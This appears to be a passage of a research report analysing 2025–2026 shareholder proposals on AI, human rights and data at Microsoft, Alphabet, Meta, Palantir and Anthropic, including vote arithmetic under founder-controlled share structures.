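The proposal followed months of reporting on Microsoft's work for the Israeli military. In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the military's use of commercial AI products had risen nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. It also reported that the military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to transcribe and translate intelligence from mass surveillance, which it could then check against its own AI targeting systems. Microsoft first publicly acknowledged the work nearly three months later, according to an AP story in Fortune.

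Microsoft (2025) said in that May statement that it had carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm for further fact-finding. After interviewing dozens of employees and studying documents, it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli defense ministry had broken its terms of service. It conceded that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on government cloud systems bought from other companies, so its finding did not cover those uses.

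On August 6, five weeks after the proponents filed, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Nine days later Microsoft opened a second review, conducted by the law firm Covington & Burling and a technical consultant. On September 25 Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had found evidence supporting elements of the report. The evidence concerned the Israeli defense ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, so Microsoft had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions.

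Neither Microsoft nor Covington looked at the ministry's stored data. Smith said that the company's privacy commitments ruled this out and that the second review relied on business records such as financial statements, internal documents and emails. This helps the proponents' case, because Microsoft probably held many of the same records in the spring, when its first review cleared the customer. Smith explained that The Guardian had sources outside Microsoft with information the company could not reach, and that this had helped the review. Both accounts can be true, since records of storage volumes are much more useful to an investigator who has been told what is stored.

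The first review may also have been weakened by poor information inside the company. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported that the head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026 after an internal investigation into whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) describes that report and notes that Microsoft's published findings do not mention the departure. If local managers did withhold information, interviews with staff would have been a weak check.

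### The arguments and the count in December 2025

The board opposed the proposal as unnecessary given Microsoft's existing human rights work, according to The National's *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza-related human rights review proposal* (2025). On November 5, a month before the vote, Microsoft's *Additional Information Regarding 2025 Annual Shareholders Meeting* (2025) described a new channel for employees to report concerns about the use of the company's technology, along with other due diligence steps.

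JLens, a Jewish investor network affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League, objected to the proposal's purpose, calling it politically motivated, aligned with the movement to boycott Israel, and aimed at one country. The complaint had some basis, because the supporting statement discussed allegations about Israel at length, although the request itself named no country. Members of a separate group, the Jewish Investor Network, co-filed the 2026 version, so Jewish investors were on both sides.

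JLens also regretted that a major proxy advisor had backed the proposal. Even with that recommendation, support was 26.3%, below Glass Lewis's 30% threshold. The filers accounted for almost none of this support. Their $80 million of stock was roughly 160,000 shares at the mid-2025 price of about $500, while 1.34 billion shares were voted in favor.

The due diligence proposal won 70 million fewer votes than the data center proposal and drew 44 million more abstentions. Some investors who were willing to ask about servers in Saudi Arabia apparently preferred not to take a side on a proposal so closely linked to Gaza.

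Most of the proposal's supporters did not also vote against directors. Hugh Johnston received the most votes against of any director, 438 million. Even if all of those came from holders who wanted the due diligence report, two-thirds of the shares voted for the report were not voted against him. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, won 93.5% of the vote. The board could reasonably expect to keep its seats if it declined the report.

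### The June 2026 report and the second filing

On June 4, 2026, Microsoft published Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, a five-page account of the second review. It repeated the September findings and said that Covington's later work had not changed them. At Microsoft's request, Covington had then gone on to suggest improvements to the company's processes. Microsoft said it was acting on those suggestions and on ideas of its own, and listed five areas of work:

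- changing the reviews it conducts before signing national security contracts
- examining how it oversees security clearances in some countries outside the US
- periodically reviewing its acceptable use policies in light of new events, with closer attention to conflict areas
- giving employees more guidance on those policies
- giving employees more ways to raise concerns, including the anonymous "Trusted Technology Review" channel

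Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*, explain that the item on security clearances covers employees whose clearances come from foreign governments. Such an employee may know what a military customer is doing but be forbidden to tell headquarters. According to The Decoder, the Guardian also reported that investigators had looked at whether Israeli staff felt divided loyalties. Microsoft's only stated plan for clearances was to take "a closer look" and make changes so that employees understood the requirements.

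The proponents were not satisfied, and Investor Advocates for Social Justice, which coordinates religious investors, explained why in *Why Investors Re-Filed the HRDD Shareholder Proposal, Despite Microsoft's Summary-of-Findings Report* (2026). The group called Microsoft's report a rare example of transparency, and cutting off the military unit commendable and even unprecedented. But it also called the report wholly inadequate, for reasons that vary in strength.

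The group's best point is that Microsoft investigated one allegation against one customer, when the group had asked whether the company's system for catching misuse works. The group wrote that journalists, rather than Microsoft's own checks, had discovered the problem. It also listed other government uses that it considered gaps in Microsoft's due diligence, including cloud services for Chinese police and surveillance companies and for the US immigration enforcement agency. Microsoft has said it does not believe the US agency uses its cloud for mass surveillance.

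Their complaint that most of the promised steps were not new is also largely fair. Microsoft wrote that it had announced the reporting channel the previous fall. Apart from annual staff training in the 2027 fiscal year, it gave no dates for any of the five areas. The group's charge that Microsoft gave no insight into its methods is slightly overstated, because the report explains that investigators used business data and not customer content. It does not explain how many people they interviewed or what they asked.

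Covington's suggestions come closest to what the proposal seeks, because they concern how well Microsoft's processes work. Microsoft published its own list of actions without attributing individual items to Covington, so shareholders cannot tell whether it rejected any advice. The reason may be legal, since company lawyers directed the investigation and a company that publishes its lawyers' analysis risks losing the right to keep related material out of court. The due diligence proposal lets Microsoft omit proprietary information but, unlike the training data proposal, does not mention legally privileged information. A proponent could remove an easy objection by letting Microsoft omit that as well.

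The harder disagreement is over what a cloud company can know. Microsoft holds that respecting customers' privacy means not reading their files, and most of its customers would insist on that. The proponents answer that a company shouldn't have to depend on reporters to learn what its customers are doing. Both positions allow checks that don't involve reading anyone's data, such as asking an intelligence agency what it intends to store before signing a contract, or reviewing an account whose storage grows unusually fast. The June measures on contract reviews and new triggers for due diligence are a step toward such checks. The requested report could explain whether those measures would have caught the Azure surveillance project.

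The proposal returned in July 2026 with the same request, in a text published by the Intercommunity Peace and Justice Center, a Catholic group in Seattle (IPJC, 2026). The lead filer was the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, a Catholic order, joined by 55 co-filers. *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a notice of exempt solicitation from Investor Advocates for Social Justice, put their combined holdings at more than $300 million, up from $80 million the year before. The number of filers fell slightly while the value of their holdings nearly quadrupled, so at least one larger investor probably joined, but the filers still hold only a tiny fraction of the votes they need.

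Microsoft will hold its annual meeting online on December 8, 2026 (Microsoft, *Annual Meeting*), so the result was still pending in early December. The proposal needs at least 15% of the vote to stay eligible for later ballots. Microsoft has also promised to keep accepting shareholder proposals through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*).

### How much the proposals explain

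Microsoft's main general disclosure on AI is its yearly Responsible AI Transparency Report. The company promised an annual AI transparency report in May 2023, more than six months before the first vote on Arjuna's proposal. In July 2023, it signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments, which also called for public reporting. The first edition appeared in May 2024, five months after the proposal received 21% of the vote. Government pressure and the company's own plans explain the report better than the vote does.

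Microsoft's latest *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) is far more detailed than anything shareholders have demanded in a vote. From July 2025 through June 2026, the company conducted more than 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses", its category for high-impact applications, and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features before release. It also revised its framework for the most capable models to cover loss of control. On the subject Arjuna raised, it described safeguards for image generators and the marking of AI-generated content with records of its origin. The review counts don't show how often a review led Microsoft to stop a product or turn away a customer, which an investor would need to know to judge whether the process works.

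Microsoft named five trends that had shaped its responsible AI program over the year, including fast-changing regulation but not shareholder pressure. The omission is weak evidence that shareholder pressure didn't shape the program, since a company has little reason to credit its critics, but it is consistent with the timing.

Press reports are the most likely reason Microsoft acted on human rights. It opened its second review nine days after The Guardian's article, and Smith thanked the newspaper when he announced the cutoff. The shareholders had filed five weeks before the article appeared, but the company took no comparable step in that time. Legal exposure in Europe may also have mattered, because Microsoft held the data in the Netherlands. Globes reported that the company was worried about possible breaches of its terms and the legal risk in Europe. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties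 filed a data protection complaint in December 2025, after the cutoff.

Employees pressed the company throughout. Protesters, some of them current or former employees, set up an encampment at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington, in August 2025 and occupied Smith's office later that month. Microsoft fired four workers who had taken part in protests. Smith addressed his September announcement to employees, and the new reporting channel is for them, so both seem connected to the protests. A year after the encampment, organizers were still calling on Microsoft to cut its ties with the Israeli military (KIRO 7, *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties*, 2026).

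The proposal most plausibly influenced the November 2025 supplement. Microsoft filed the supplement as proxy material for the coming meeting, and it would have had little reason to describe these measures to shareholders then if the human rights proposals had not been on the ballot. The ballot led Microsoft to explain the measures to investors by a fixed date, even if the measures had other causes.

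The December 2025 vote did not bring about the basic disclosure in the June 2026 summary, because Microsoft had already promised in August 2025 to publish the review's findings. The vote could have encouraged the company to add the part about improving its processes. Microsoft named shareholders, employees and the public among those who had raised concerns, and The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reported the new measures alongside the protests and the December vote. Microsoft has not said when it asked Covington for that further advice. If the request came before December 5, the 26.3% result could not have prompted it, though the pending proposal still might have.

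## Alphabet and Meta: AI proposals where the founders hold most of the votes

The founders of Alphabet and Meta hold enough votes to defeat an AI proposal even if every outside investor supports it. Both companies have a dual-class share structure, in which the Class A shares sold to the public carry one vote each and the Class B shares, held mostly by founders, carry ten. Alphabet also has Class C stock with no vote. In April 2026 Larry Page held 27.4% of Alphabet's votes and Sergey Brin 25.3%, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg held 60.8% of Meta's votes, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), with about 13% of its stock.

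The best-supported AI proposal at Alphabet or Meta in 2026 received 12.3% of the vote. Its support among outside holders was probably about 30%.

### Training data

The National Legal and Policy Center, the conservative group that filed proposals on training data at Apple and Microsoft, asked Alphabet and Meta for the same yearly risk report. Support barely changed between 2025 and 2026, going from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet and from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026).

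The group based its case on each company's privacy record, citing a €1.2 billion fine against Meta under EU data protection law and Alphabet's settlement of a lawsuit over tracking people who browsed in "private" mode. Alphabet's board replied that the company tracks the origin and use of the data behind all its AI systems, and that website publishers have been able to opt out of AI training since 2023. Meta's board was more specific about sources, saying the company trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts and on people's chats with its AI, but not on private messages unless someone in the conversation shares them with the AI. Neither board gave any measure of how well its controls work, which the last part of the request asked for.

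### False information, advertising and surveillance

Since 2024, investors at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have also filed proposals on deepfakes, discrimination by generative AI, and how AI-targeted advertising affects human rights. Meta's 2025 ballot included a proposal on deepfakes, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) Proxy Filing summary*. Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026) reports that all the 2025 AI proposals at Alphabet and Meta failed, with support no higher than the low teens in percentage terms.

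In 2026 Vancity Investment Management, a Canadian firm, asked Alphabet to commission an outside assessment of what more the company could do about false information from its AI. Vancity cited a finding by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, that Google's Gemini repeated false claims nearly 17% of the time. It also noted that Google had withdrawn its Gemma model from a developer platform in 2025, after a US senator complained that the model had invented criminal allegations about her.

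Alphabet's board answered with a long list of the company's work, including more than 350 exercises in 2025 in which staff tried to make its models misbehave, a published set of accuracy tests, and invisible watermarks for AI-generated content. It also named three outside evaluators, including the AI safety group Apollo Research. This partly met Vancity's request, but Vancity had asked for an independent view of what was missing, and the board described only what the company already does. Glass Lewis found that the training data request had the most outside support of any AI proposal, so Vancity's must have won less than 12.3%.

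In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI products to choose the posts and ads they see. Mercy Investment Services, a Catholic investor, and two co-filers asked the board to oversee a data protection impact assessment, a structured review of the privacy risks of handling personal data. Their main complaint was that users could not fully opt out. The board replied that people can adjust their ad preferences and that Meta does not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics to target ads. None of the controls the board listed lets people keep using the chatbot while stopping Meta from using their conversations. The proposal won 6.6% of the vote.

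Another 2026 proposal at Alphabet, similar to the human rights proposal at Microsoft, came from clients of Zevin Asset Management and their co-filers. They asked for a report on how gaps in Google's oversight of data could allow its products and cloud services to aid government surveillance or targeting. They cited Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government, and alleged that its terms limit Google's power to restrict how the government uses the service. The board described the company's security program and its published counts of government requests for data, but did not mention Nimbus.

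### Data centers and climate targets

Alphabet aims to halve its emissions between 2019 and 2030. A Trillium fund and its co-filers said in their proposal that emissions had instead risen 51% by 2024, and asked how the company would meet its climate commitments given the energy its AI data centers need. The US shareholder advocacy group As You Sow and the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) led a nearly identical filing at Meta. They said emissions from the power used by Meta's data centers had risen 223% since 2019.

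Meta's board replied that the company has matched all its electricity use with clean and renewable energy since 2020. Both statements can be true because Meta buys clean power under long-term contracts and counts it against its consumption, while a particular data center draws on whatever its local grid supplies. The proponents noted that the utility in Louisiana planned three gas turbines to serve a new Meta site. Alphabet's board pointed to its annual environmental report and acknowledged that AI made its forecasts uncertain, but did not say whether it still expected to reach the 2030 target. The proposals won 7.4% at Alphabet and 6.9% at Meta.

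Inspire Investing, from the other political side, asked Alphabet to explain how water use at the same data centers serves shareholder value, and to avoid "non-fiduciary metrics". The board opposed this proposal too, saying the company already publishes water figures for each data center location.

### Who on Alphabet's board is responsible for AI

SHARE, the Canadian group that withdrew its UnitedHealth proposal after an agreement, led the only 2026 proposal on how Alphabet's board oversees AI. On behalf of the United Church of Canada's pension plan, it asked the board to make the audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI and its risks to human rights.

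The filing responded to changes Alphabet made in October 2025, when it set up a separate Risk and Compliance Committee and rewrote its committees' charters. SHARE said the rewrite had removed the oversight of civil and human rights that the board added in 2020. The board did not dispute this. It replied that AI strategy belongs to the full board, that the new committee covers AI-related legal and policy risks "as needed", and that broad charters let committees adapt.

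Only 3.7% of votes favored the request. Glass Lewis suggests that investors are reluctant to override a board's arrangements unless the proponent has identified a clear problem, and that some may think audit committees already have too much to do. The choice of committee probably also reduced support, because an investor who wanted firmer oversight of AI could reasonably have preferred the new risk committee, which Alphabet had created for that kind of work seven months before the vote.

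None of the twenty shareholder proposals at Alphabet and Meta in 2026 was about testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities or about losing control of them. Yet Meta's lead independent director wrote in a letter to shareholders in the proxy statement that the company's vision is to develop "personal superintelligence".

### Calculating outside support

Companies with two classes of stock usually report a single total, so outsiders have to work out how the public shareholders voted. Suppose every share votes and the founders vote all of theirs against. All the votes in favor then come from outside holders, who cast only the part of the vote that the founders do not. This gives:

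outside support = reported support ÷ (1 − founders' share of all votes)

Glass Lewis put the founders' share of the vote at 52.9% at Alphabet's June meeting, slightly above the April figure. If the founders voted against the training data proposal, its 12.3% support amounts to 26.1% of the remaining votes (12.3% ÷ 0.471). The same calculation for Meta gives 26.0% (10.2% ÷ 0.392).

These are lower bounds because some outside holders do not vote. The founders' share of the votes cast is therefore larger than their share of total voting power, and the votes in favor come from a smaller outside group. For example, Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) lists 504 million votes for the training data proposal and 4,447 million against. Zuckerberg's shares carry 3,419 million votes, or 69% of the total cast. Without them, 33% of the remaining 1,532 million votes were in favor.

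The calculation depends on Zuckerberg voting against. If he had abstained, outside support would be the reported 10.2%, but the vote counts all but rule that out. Nearly all the Class B shares were represented at the meeting, and no shareholder proposal drew more than 35 million abstentions or 1,350 million votes in favor. Only the totals against were large enough to include his 3,419 million votes.

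The estimate for Alphabet is rougher. About 12.95 billion votes were represented at the meeting, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), and the founders' shares carry about 7.48 billion of them. If both founders voted against, support among the outside votes represented was about 29%. The true figure is higher because the 12.95 billion includes broker non-votes, which do not count for or against. If there were as many broker non-votes as in 2023, support was about 31%.

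| 2026 proposal | Reported support | Outside support if every share had voted | Outside support allowing for turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: training data | 10.2% | 26% | 33% |
| Meta: climate targets | 6.9% | 18% | 22% |
| Meta: chatbot data and ads | 6.6% | 17% | 21% |
| Alphabet: training data | 12.3% | 26% | at least 29% |
| Alphabet: climate targets | 7.4% | 16% | at least 17% |
| Alphabet: audit committee and AI | 3.7% | 8% | at least 8% |

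After the adjustment, outside shareholders at Alphabet, Meta and Amazon supported similar climate proposals at about the same rate. In the raw results, the proposal at Amazon, where all shares have equal votes, won 18.4%, far more than those at Alphabet and Meta.

Adjusting for the founders' votes reverses the comparison on training data. The request won 11.57% at Apple in February 2025 and 13.4% at Microsoft that December, so outside holders at Alphabet and Meta supported it at no less than twice those rates. Both companies earn most of their money from advertising based on personal data, and the proponent could cite more privacy cases against them. Some investors may also be more willing to vote against a board they cannot defeat. The vote totals cannot distinguish between these explanations.

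Outside support also depends heavily on a few large managers. According to their latest filings, BlackRock and Fidelity's parent, FMR, could together vote about 271 million Meta shares, or more than a sixth of the outside votes cast in 2026. If both opposed the training data proposal, switching their votes would have raised outside support above 50%.

### How founder votes can make a proposal excludable

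The resubmission rule applies its thresholds to the reported vote, which includes the founders' votes. At a company with a controlling founder, a proposal therefore needs much more support from outside holders to stay eligible than those thresholds suggest.

| Votes on the subject in five years | Support the rule requires | Outside support needed at Meta | Outside support needed at Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
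| One | 5% | 16% | at least 11% |
| Two | 15% | 48% | at least 35% |
| Three or more | 25% | 81% | at least 59% |

These figures use the 2026 turnout and assume that the founders vote against. Shareholders have voted on the training data request twice at each company, most recently giving it 12.3% and 10.2% support, short of the 15% threshold. Alphabet and Meta may therefore leave the subject off their ballots through 2029. Without the founders' votes, the proposal would have passed even the 25% threshold at both companies.

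A worse case is the request by the Illinois state treasurer and a Schroders fund that Meta report results separately for each class of stock, which would make most of the arithmetic above unnecessary. An earlier version won 17.13% in 2024, according to PRI's *Disclosure of voting results based on class of shares*, and the request came to a vote again in 2025. In 2026 it won 20.1%, or about 65% of the outside votes cast. It needed 25% because this was the third vote, so Meta may now exclude a request that most outside voters supported. Meta's board had called the disclosure unnecessary and uncommon among companies with similar share structures.

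The audit committee proposal at Alphabet fell short of the 5% needed for resubmission. Outside shareholders also gave it little support, so the founders' votes matter less to that result. The chatbot proposal at Meta passed 5% and can probably be resubmitted, unless Meta argues that it repeats a 2025 proposal on data collection. To remain eligible after a second vote, it would need to more than double its outside support.

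Companies can choose whether to exclude proposals, and neither Alphabet nor Meta has used the rules aggressively. Glass Lewis counted one exclusion notice from Alphabet and none from Meta for 2026. But Alphabet's board told shareholders that it is less inclined to support proposals "repeatedly submitted despite receiving low historical support from our shareholders", and support at Alphabet is low partly because of the founders' votes.

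### One share, one vote

The pension plan of NorthStar Asset Management, a US investment firm, asked both companies to give every share one vote and suggested phasing out unequal voting over up to seven years. The proposal won 31.2% of the vote at Alphabet and 26.5% at Meta in 2026. Most outside holders supported it. Outside support would have been about two-thirds at each company even if every share had voted, and it was 85% of the outside votes cast at Meta.

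Other estimates for Alphabet are even higher. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* puts support at 96%, and the proponents claim 98% for 2025 in the text on PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Both figures cover only Class A holders and assume that every Class B share voted no. People other than Page and Brin, including the director John Doerr, hold about a tenth of the Class B stock. If only the founders' votes are excluded, support in 2026 was at least 73%.

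The result has hardly changed in years. Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023) reports 3.94 billion votes for the proposal and 8.87 billion against, or 30.8% support. At Meta the proposal is close to becoming excludable. Shareholders there have voted on it at least three times in five years, so it needs 25% support, and it would have fallen short if outside support had been 80% instead of 85%.

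Alphabet's board defends the structure mainly by pointing to the company's results. It argues that founder control protects management from short-term pressure and allows large, risky investments, including in AI. Alphabet's shares returned 204% from 2023 through 2025, outperforming about 93% of the S&P 100, an index of the largest US companies. But one company's success cannot show that its voting structure was the cause, and many companies whose shares carry equal votes also invested heavily in AI. Meta's board says various studies have found that such structures do not hurt performance, but it names none of them.

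The proponents argue that control without matching ownership removes accountability. At Meta they cite a $190 million settlement of a shareholder lawsuit over privacy, and an October 2025 fall in the share price that erased $214 billion of market value after investors were alarmed by its AI spending. The settlement is the better evidence, because a share price can fall when investors are too impatient, and the boards say founder control guards against that impatience. At Alphabet the proponents object that the founders used their votes to push through the non-voting Class C stock over the opposition of other shareholders. Alphabet pays employees partly in Class C shares, which dilute the founders' ownership but not their votes, and in 2026 it asked for 200 million more of them.

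Both boards also say that independent directors hold management to account. This is their weakest argument, because the founders decide who the directors are. At Meta in 2026, shareholders withheld 859 million votes from John Elkann, the chief executive of the investment company Exor. That was about 55% of the outside votes cast, but he won re-election with 83% of the total. Alphabet requires its directors to win a majority, but Page and Brin together have enough votes to provide one. Outside holders at both companies therefore cannot vote out directors who ignore a non-binding vote, which is the main threat that gives such votes force elsewhere.

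The seven-year phase-out is meant as a compromise. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large US pension funds and other asset owners, thinks special voting rights should not last indefinitely, so it recommends this phase-out. Alphabet went public in 2004, and Page and Brin no longer run it day to day, so the case for keeping their extra votes is weaker than it was. Alphabet responds that the two still closely oversee its strategy as directors.

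Founder control could reduce or increase AI risk. A founder could delay a dangerous model without fear of losing the company to impatient investors, or release it over the objections of outside shareholders, whose votes could not stop him. Neither company's structure obliges its founders to use their control for safety.

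## Palantir and Anthropic: special founder shares at AI companies

At Alphabet and Meta, founders keep control by holding shares with ten votes each, so they could lose control by selling enough of those shares. Palantir, which sells data and AI software to governments and companies, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, have each created a special class of stock that keeps the founders' voting power at about half of the total, even if they sell most of their other stock.

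About 12.5% of the votes at Palantir's June 2026 annual meeting favored a report on human rights. The proponents calculated that 56% of outside investors had supported it, but the correct figure is about 25%. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and has not yet held an annual meeting as a listed company. Anthropic combines founder control with a legal duty to the public and a trust that elects most of its directors.

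### The request to Palantir

The Congregation of the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, a Catholic order, filed its proposal in December 2025. "We're investors, but we're also Catholics," Sister Susan Francois, the order's treasurer, told Global Sisters Report. The sisters asked the board to publish the results of a human rights impact assessment, a study of how a company's products affect or could affect people's rights. Under the proposal, Palantir could omit proprietary information and keep the cost reasonable.

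Palantir printed the sisters' full argument in its 2026 proxy statement. They alleged that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses Palantir's AI to combine migrants' social media activity with private data and find people to detain and deport. They also raised concerns about health records and predictive policing. Palantir states in its human rights policy that it follows the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, but the sisters pointed out that the company does not disclose whether it carries out the assessments those principles recommend.

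The Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) led a second proposal for an independent report on how Palantir determines whether its military customers use its products to violate human rights or the laws of war.

The board answered both proposals in one statement. It said that Palantir is a software company whose customers own their data, and it denied selling predictive policing tools, building a master database of Americans, or having any part in the automated targeting systems that Israel's military allegedly uses in Gaza. It also said that staff screen customers before taking them on, and that the company had refused work with some government agencies, for example in China, because of human rights concerns.

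The board's main objection was that secrecy requirements in Palantir's contracts and US classification law would prevent the company from assessing some of its work, including its work for ICE, and that an outside assessor could not see that work at all. This is a serious obstacle for classified contracts, because disclosure can be a crime, but the objection is much weaker for the rest of the business. Palantir could, for instance, assess its commercial and hospital work and leave out confidential details. It could also publish how many customers it has turned away and why, without revealing anything about the customers it kept.

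Larger investors made similar requests. In February 2026 the New York City Comptroller's *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* asked the board to commission an independent review of the company's work for the Department of Homeland Security, including ICE. The comptroller advises five city pension systems with about $311 billion in assets. In May, 34 investors wrote to the board about the same kind of risk.

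### How Palantir's Class F shares work

Palantir's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. A voting trust holds all 1,005,000 Class F shares for the three founders (chief executive Alex Karp, president Stephen Cohen and chairman Peter Thiel). In April 2026 the founders held about 7% of the Class A and Class B stock, which carried 31% of those classes' votes. The Class F shares raise the founders' share of the total vote to 49.999999%.

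For a shareholder proposal, the calculation works like this:

1. Palantir counts the votes represented at the meeting that belong to everyone except the founders.
2. It counts the founders' own Class A and Class B votes.
3. It gives the Class F shares enough votes to bring the founders' total to 49.999999% of all the votes. That is almost exactly the outside votes minus the founders' own.
4. If the founders' own shares already exceed that percentage, the Class F shares get no votes.

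| Millions of votes | If all outside votes are represented | If half are represented |
|---|---|---|
| Outside holders | 2,282 | 1,141 |
| Founders' Class A and Class B shares | 1,016 | 1,016 |
| Class F shares | 1,266 | 125 |
| Founders' total | 2,282 | 1,141 |

Founders can therefore sell stock without losing voting power. If they sold 10 million Class A shares to the public, they would lose 10 million votes and outside holders would gain 10 million, so the Class F shares would gain 20 million votes to make up the difference.

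The adjustment ends only if the founders' combined holdings fall below 100 million shares and similar securities. After that, each Class F share would carry ten votes, for a total of about 10 million. At the current share count, 100 million is about 4% of the Class A and Class B stock. Because the threshold is a number of shares rather than a percentage, the founders can keep control with a smaller part of the company as Palantir issues more stock. The charter also lowers the threshold if a founder leaves the voting agreement.

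When two founders agree, they decide how the trust votes. If no two agree on a shareholder proposal, the trust abstains, and Palantir counts abstentions as votes against.

The founders hold slightly less than half the votes, so outside holders could defeat them only by voting almost unanimously. If every share had been voted in June 2026, outside holders would have had 92 more votes than the founders out of 4.6 billion. A proposal that the founders opposed would have failed if holders of 46 outside votes had not supported it.

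### Checking the 56% figure

Palantir reported the official result in a Form 8-K after the June 3 meeting. Investor Advocates for Social Justice, the group that worked with the sisters, put support at 13%, while PRI's *Human Rights Impact Assessment at Palantir Technologies* gives 12.47%. Investor Advocates then announced that 56% of non-insider shareholders had voted in favor, and repeated the figure when the sisters refiled the proposal in October.

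Palantir's founders always have almost exactly half the votes, so if they vote against a proposal, outside support is about twice the official figure. The official figure here was 13%, which puts outside support at 25% or 26%. If 56% of outside votes had been in favor, as claimed, the official result would have been about 28%.

The group's general method was sound. It subtracted the insiders' votes from the total, assuming that they had all voted against. But it mistakenly took the insiders' holdings from an ownership table in the proxy statement, which lists 157.1 million Class B shares for Palantir's directors and executives, although only 100.2 million existed. SEC rules require the table to include shares that a person could acquire within 60 days. According to a footnote, it therefore counts 59.5 million shares that Karp, Cohen and another executive could obtain through stock options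 and awards but did not yet own. At ten votes a share, the group subtracted 595 million votes that nobody could have cast.

The group's figure implies that about half of the outside votes were represented at the meeting. At that turnout, the group's calculation and the corrected one are roughly as follows.

| Millions of votes | The group's method | Counting only shares that insiders held |
|---|---|---|
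| All votes represented | 2,282 | 2,282 |
| Insiders' Class A and Class B votes | 1,650 | 1,055 |
| Class F votes | 125 | 125 |
| Votes left for other holders | 507 | 1,102 |
| Votes for the proposal | 285 | 285 |
| Support among other holders | 56% | 26% |

The corrected result is still good for a proposal of this kind. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) reports that social proposals averaged 15% support in 2026. Palantir's outside shareholders supported the assessment at almost the same rate as Microsoft's shareholders supported the due diligence report, which received 26.3% of the vote in December 2025.

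Investor Advocates for Social Justice named Norges Bank, the California pension fund CalPERS and New York City's pension plans among the supporters, but did not know how the largest index fund managers voted. BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street and Geode together own more than 22% of the company, so they may have cast nearly half of the outside votes. If all four voted against the proposal, almost half of the other outside votes were in favor.

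Palantir has refused to carry out the assessment, again citing confidentiality. The refiled proposal adds allegations about military strikes in Iran that killed 123 children. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

As at Alphabet and Meta, the founders' votes also make it harder to keep the subject on the ballot. To meet the SEC's three resubmission thresholds, a proposal at Palantir needs about 10%, 30% and 50% of outside votes. If the 2026 vote counts as the first on this subject, the proposal easily met the first threshold. With the same support in 2027, it would miss the second, and Palantir could exclude proposals on the subject through 2030.

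### What buyers of Anthropic stock received

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private sale, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The company has five classes of common stock, described on the cover of its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement it filed in October. The public could buy only Class A.

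| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
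| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires | Yes |

The seven co-founders are Dario Amodei (chief executive), Daniela Amodei (president), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together they own roughly 10% of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, which would leave the group with about 2%, but the single Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the vote. Anthropic warned investors that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote.

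The trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, chooses a majority of the directors. Through the Class F share, the founders decide the election of the rest. Four of the trust's five seats were filled in October 2026. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and the other members are the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The trustees influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. They do not manage it or set its strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

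Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for "the long-term benefit of humanity". Delaware law requires such companies to report to shareholders at least every two years on how they have promoted their purpose. Anthropic's investors therefore do not need to win a vote to get this report, although the board chooses the standards for measuring progress.

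Anthropic's founder share carries a majority of the votes by itself, so the founders can defeat a shareholder proposal even if every other holder supports it. The majority also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the rules of Nasdaq, where it trades, and Nasdaq exempts such companies from its requirement that most directors be independent. Palantir's founders hold just under half of the votes, so its board must meet that requirement.

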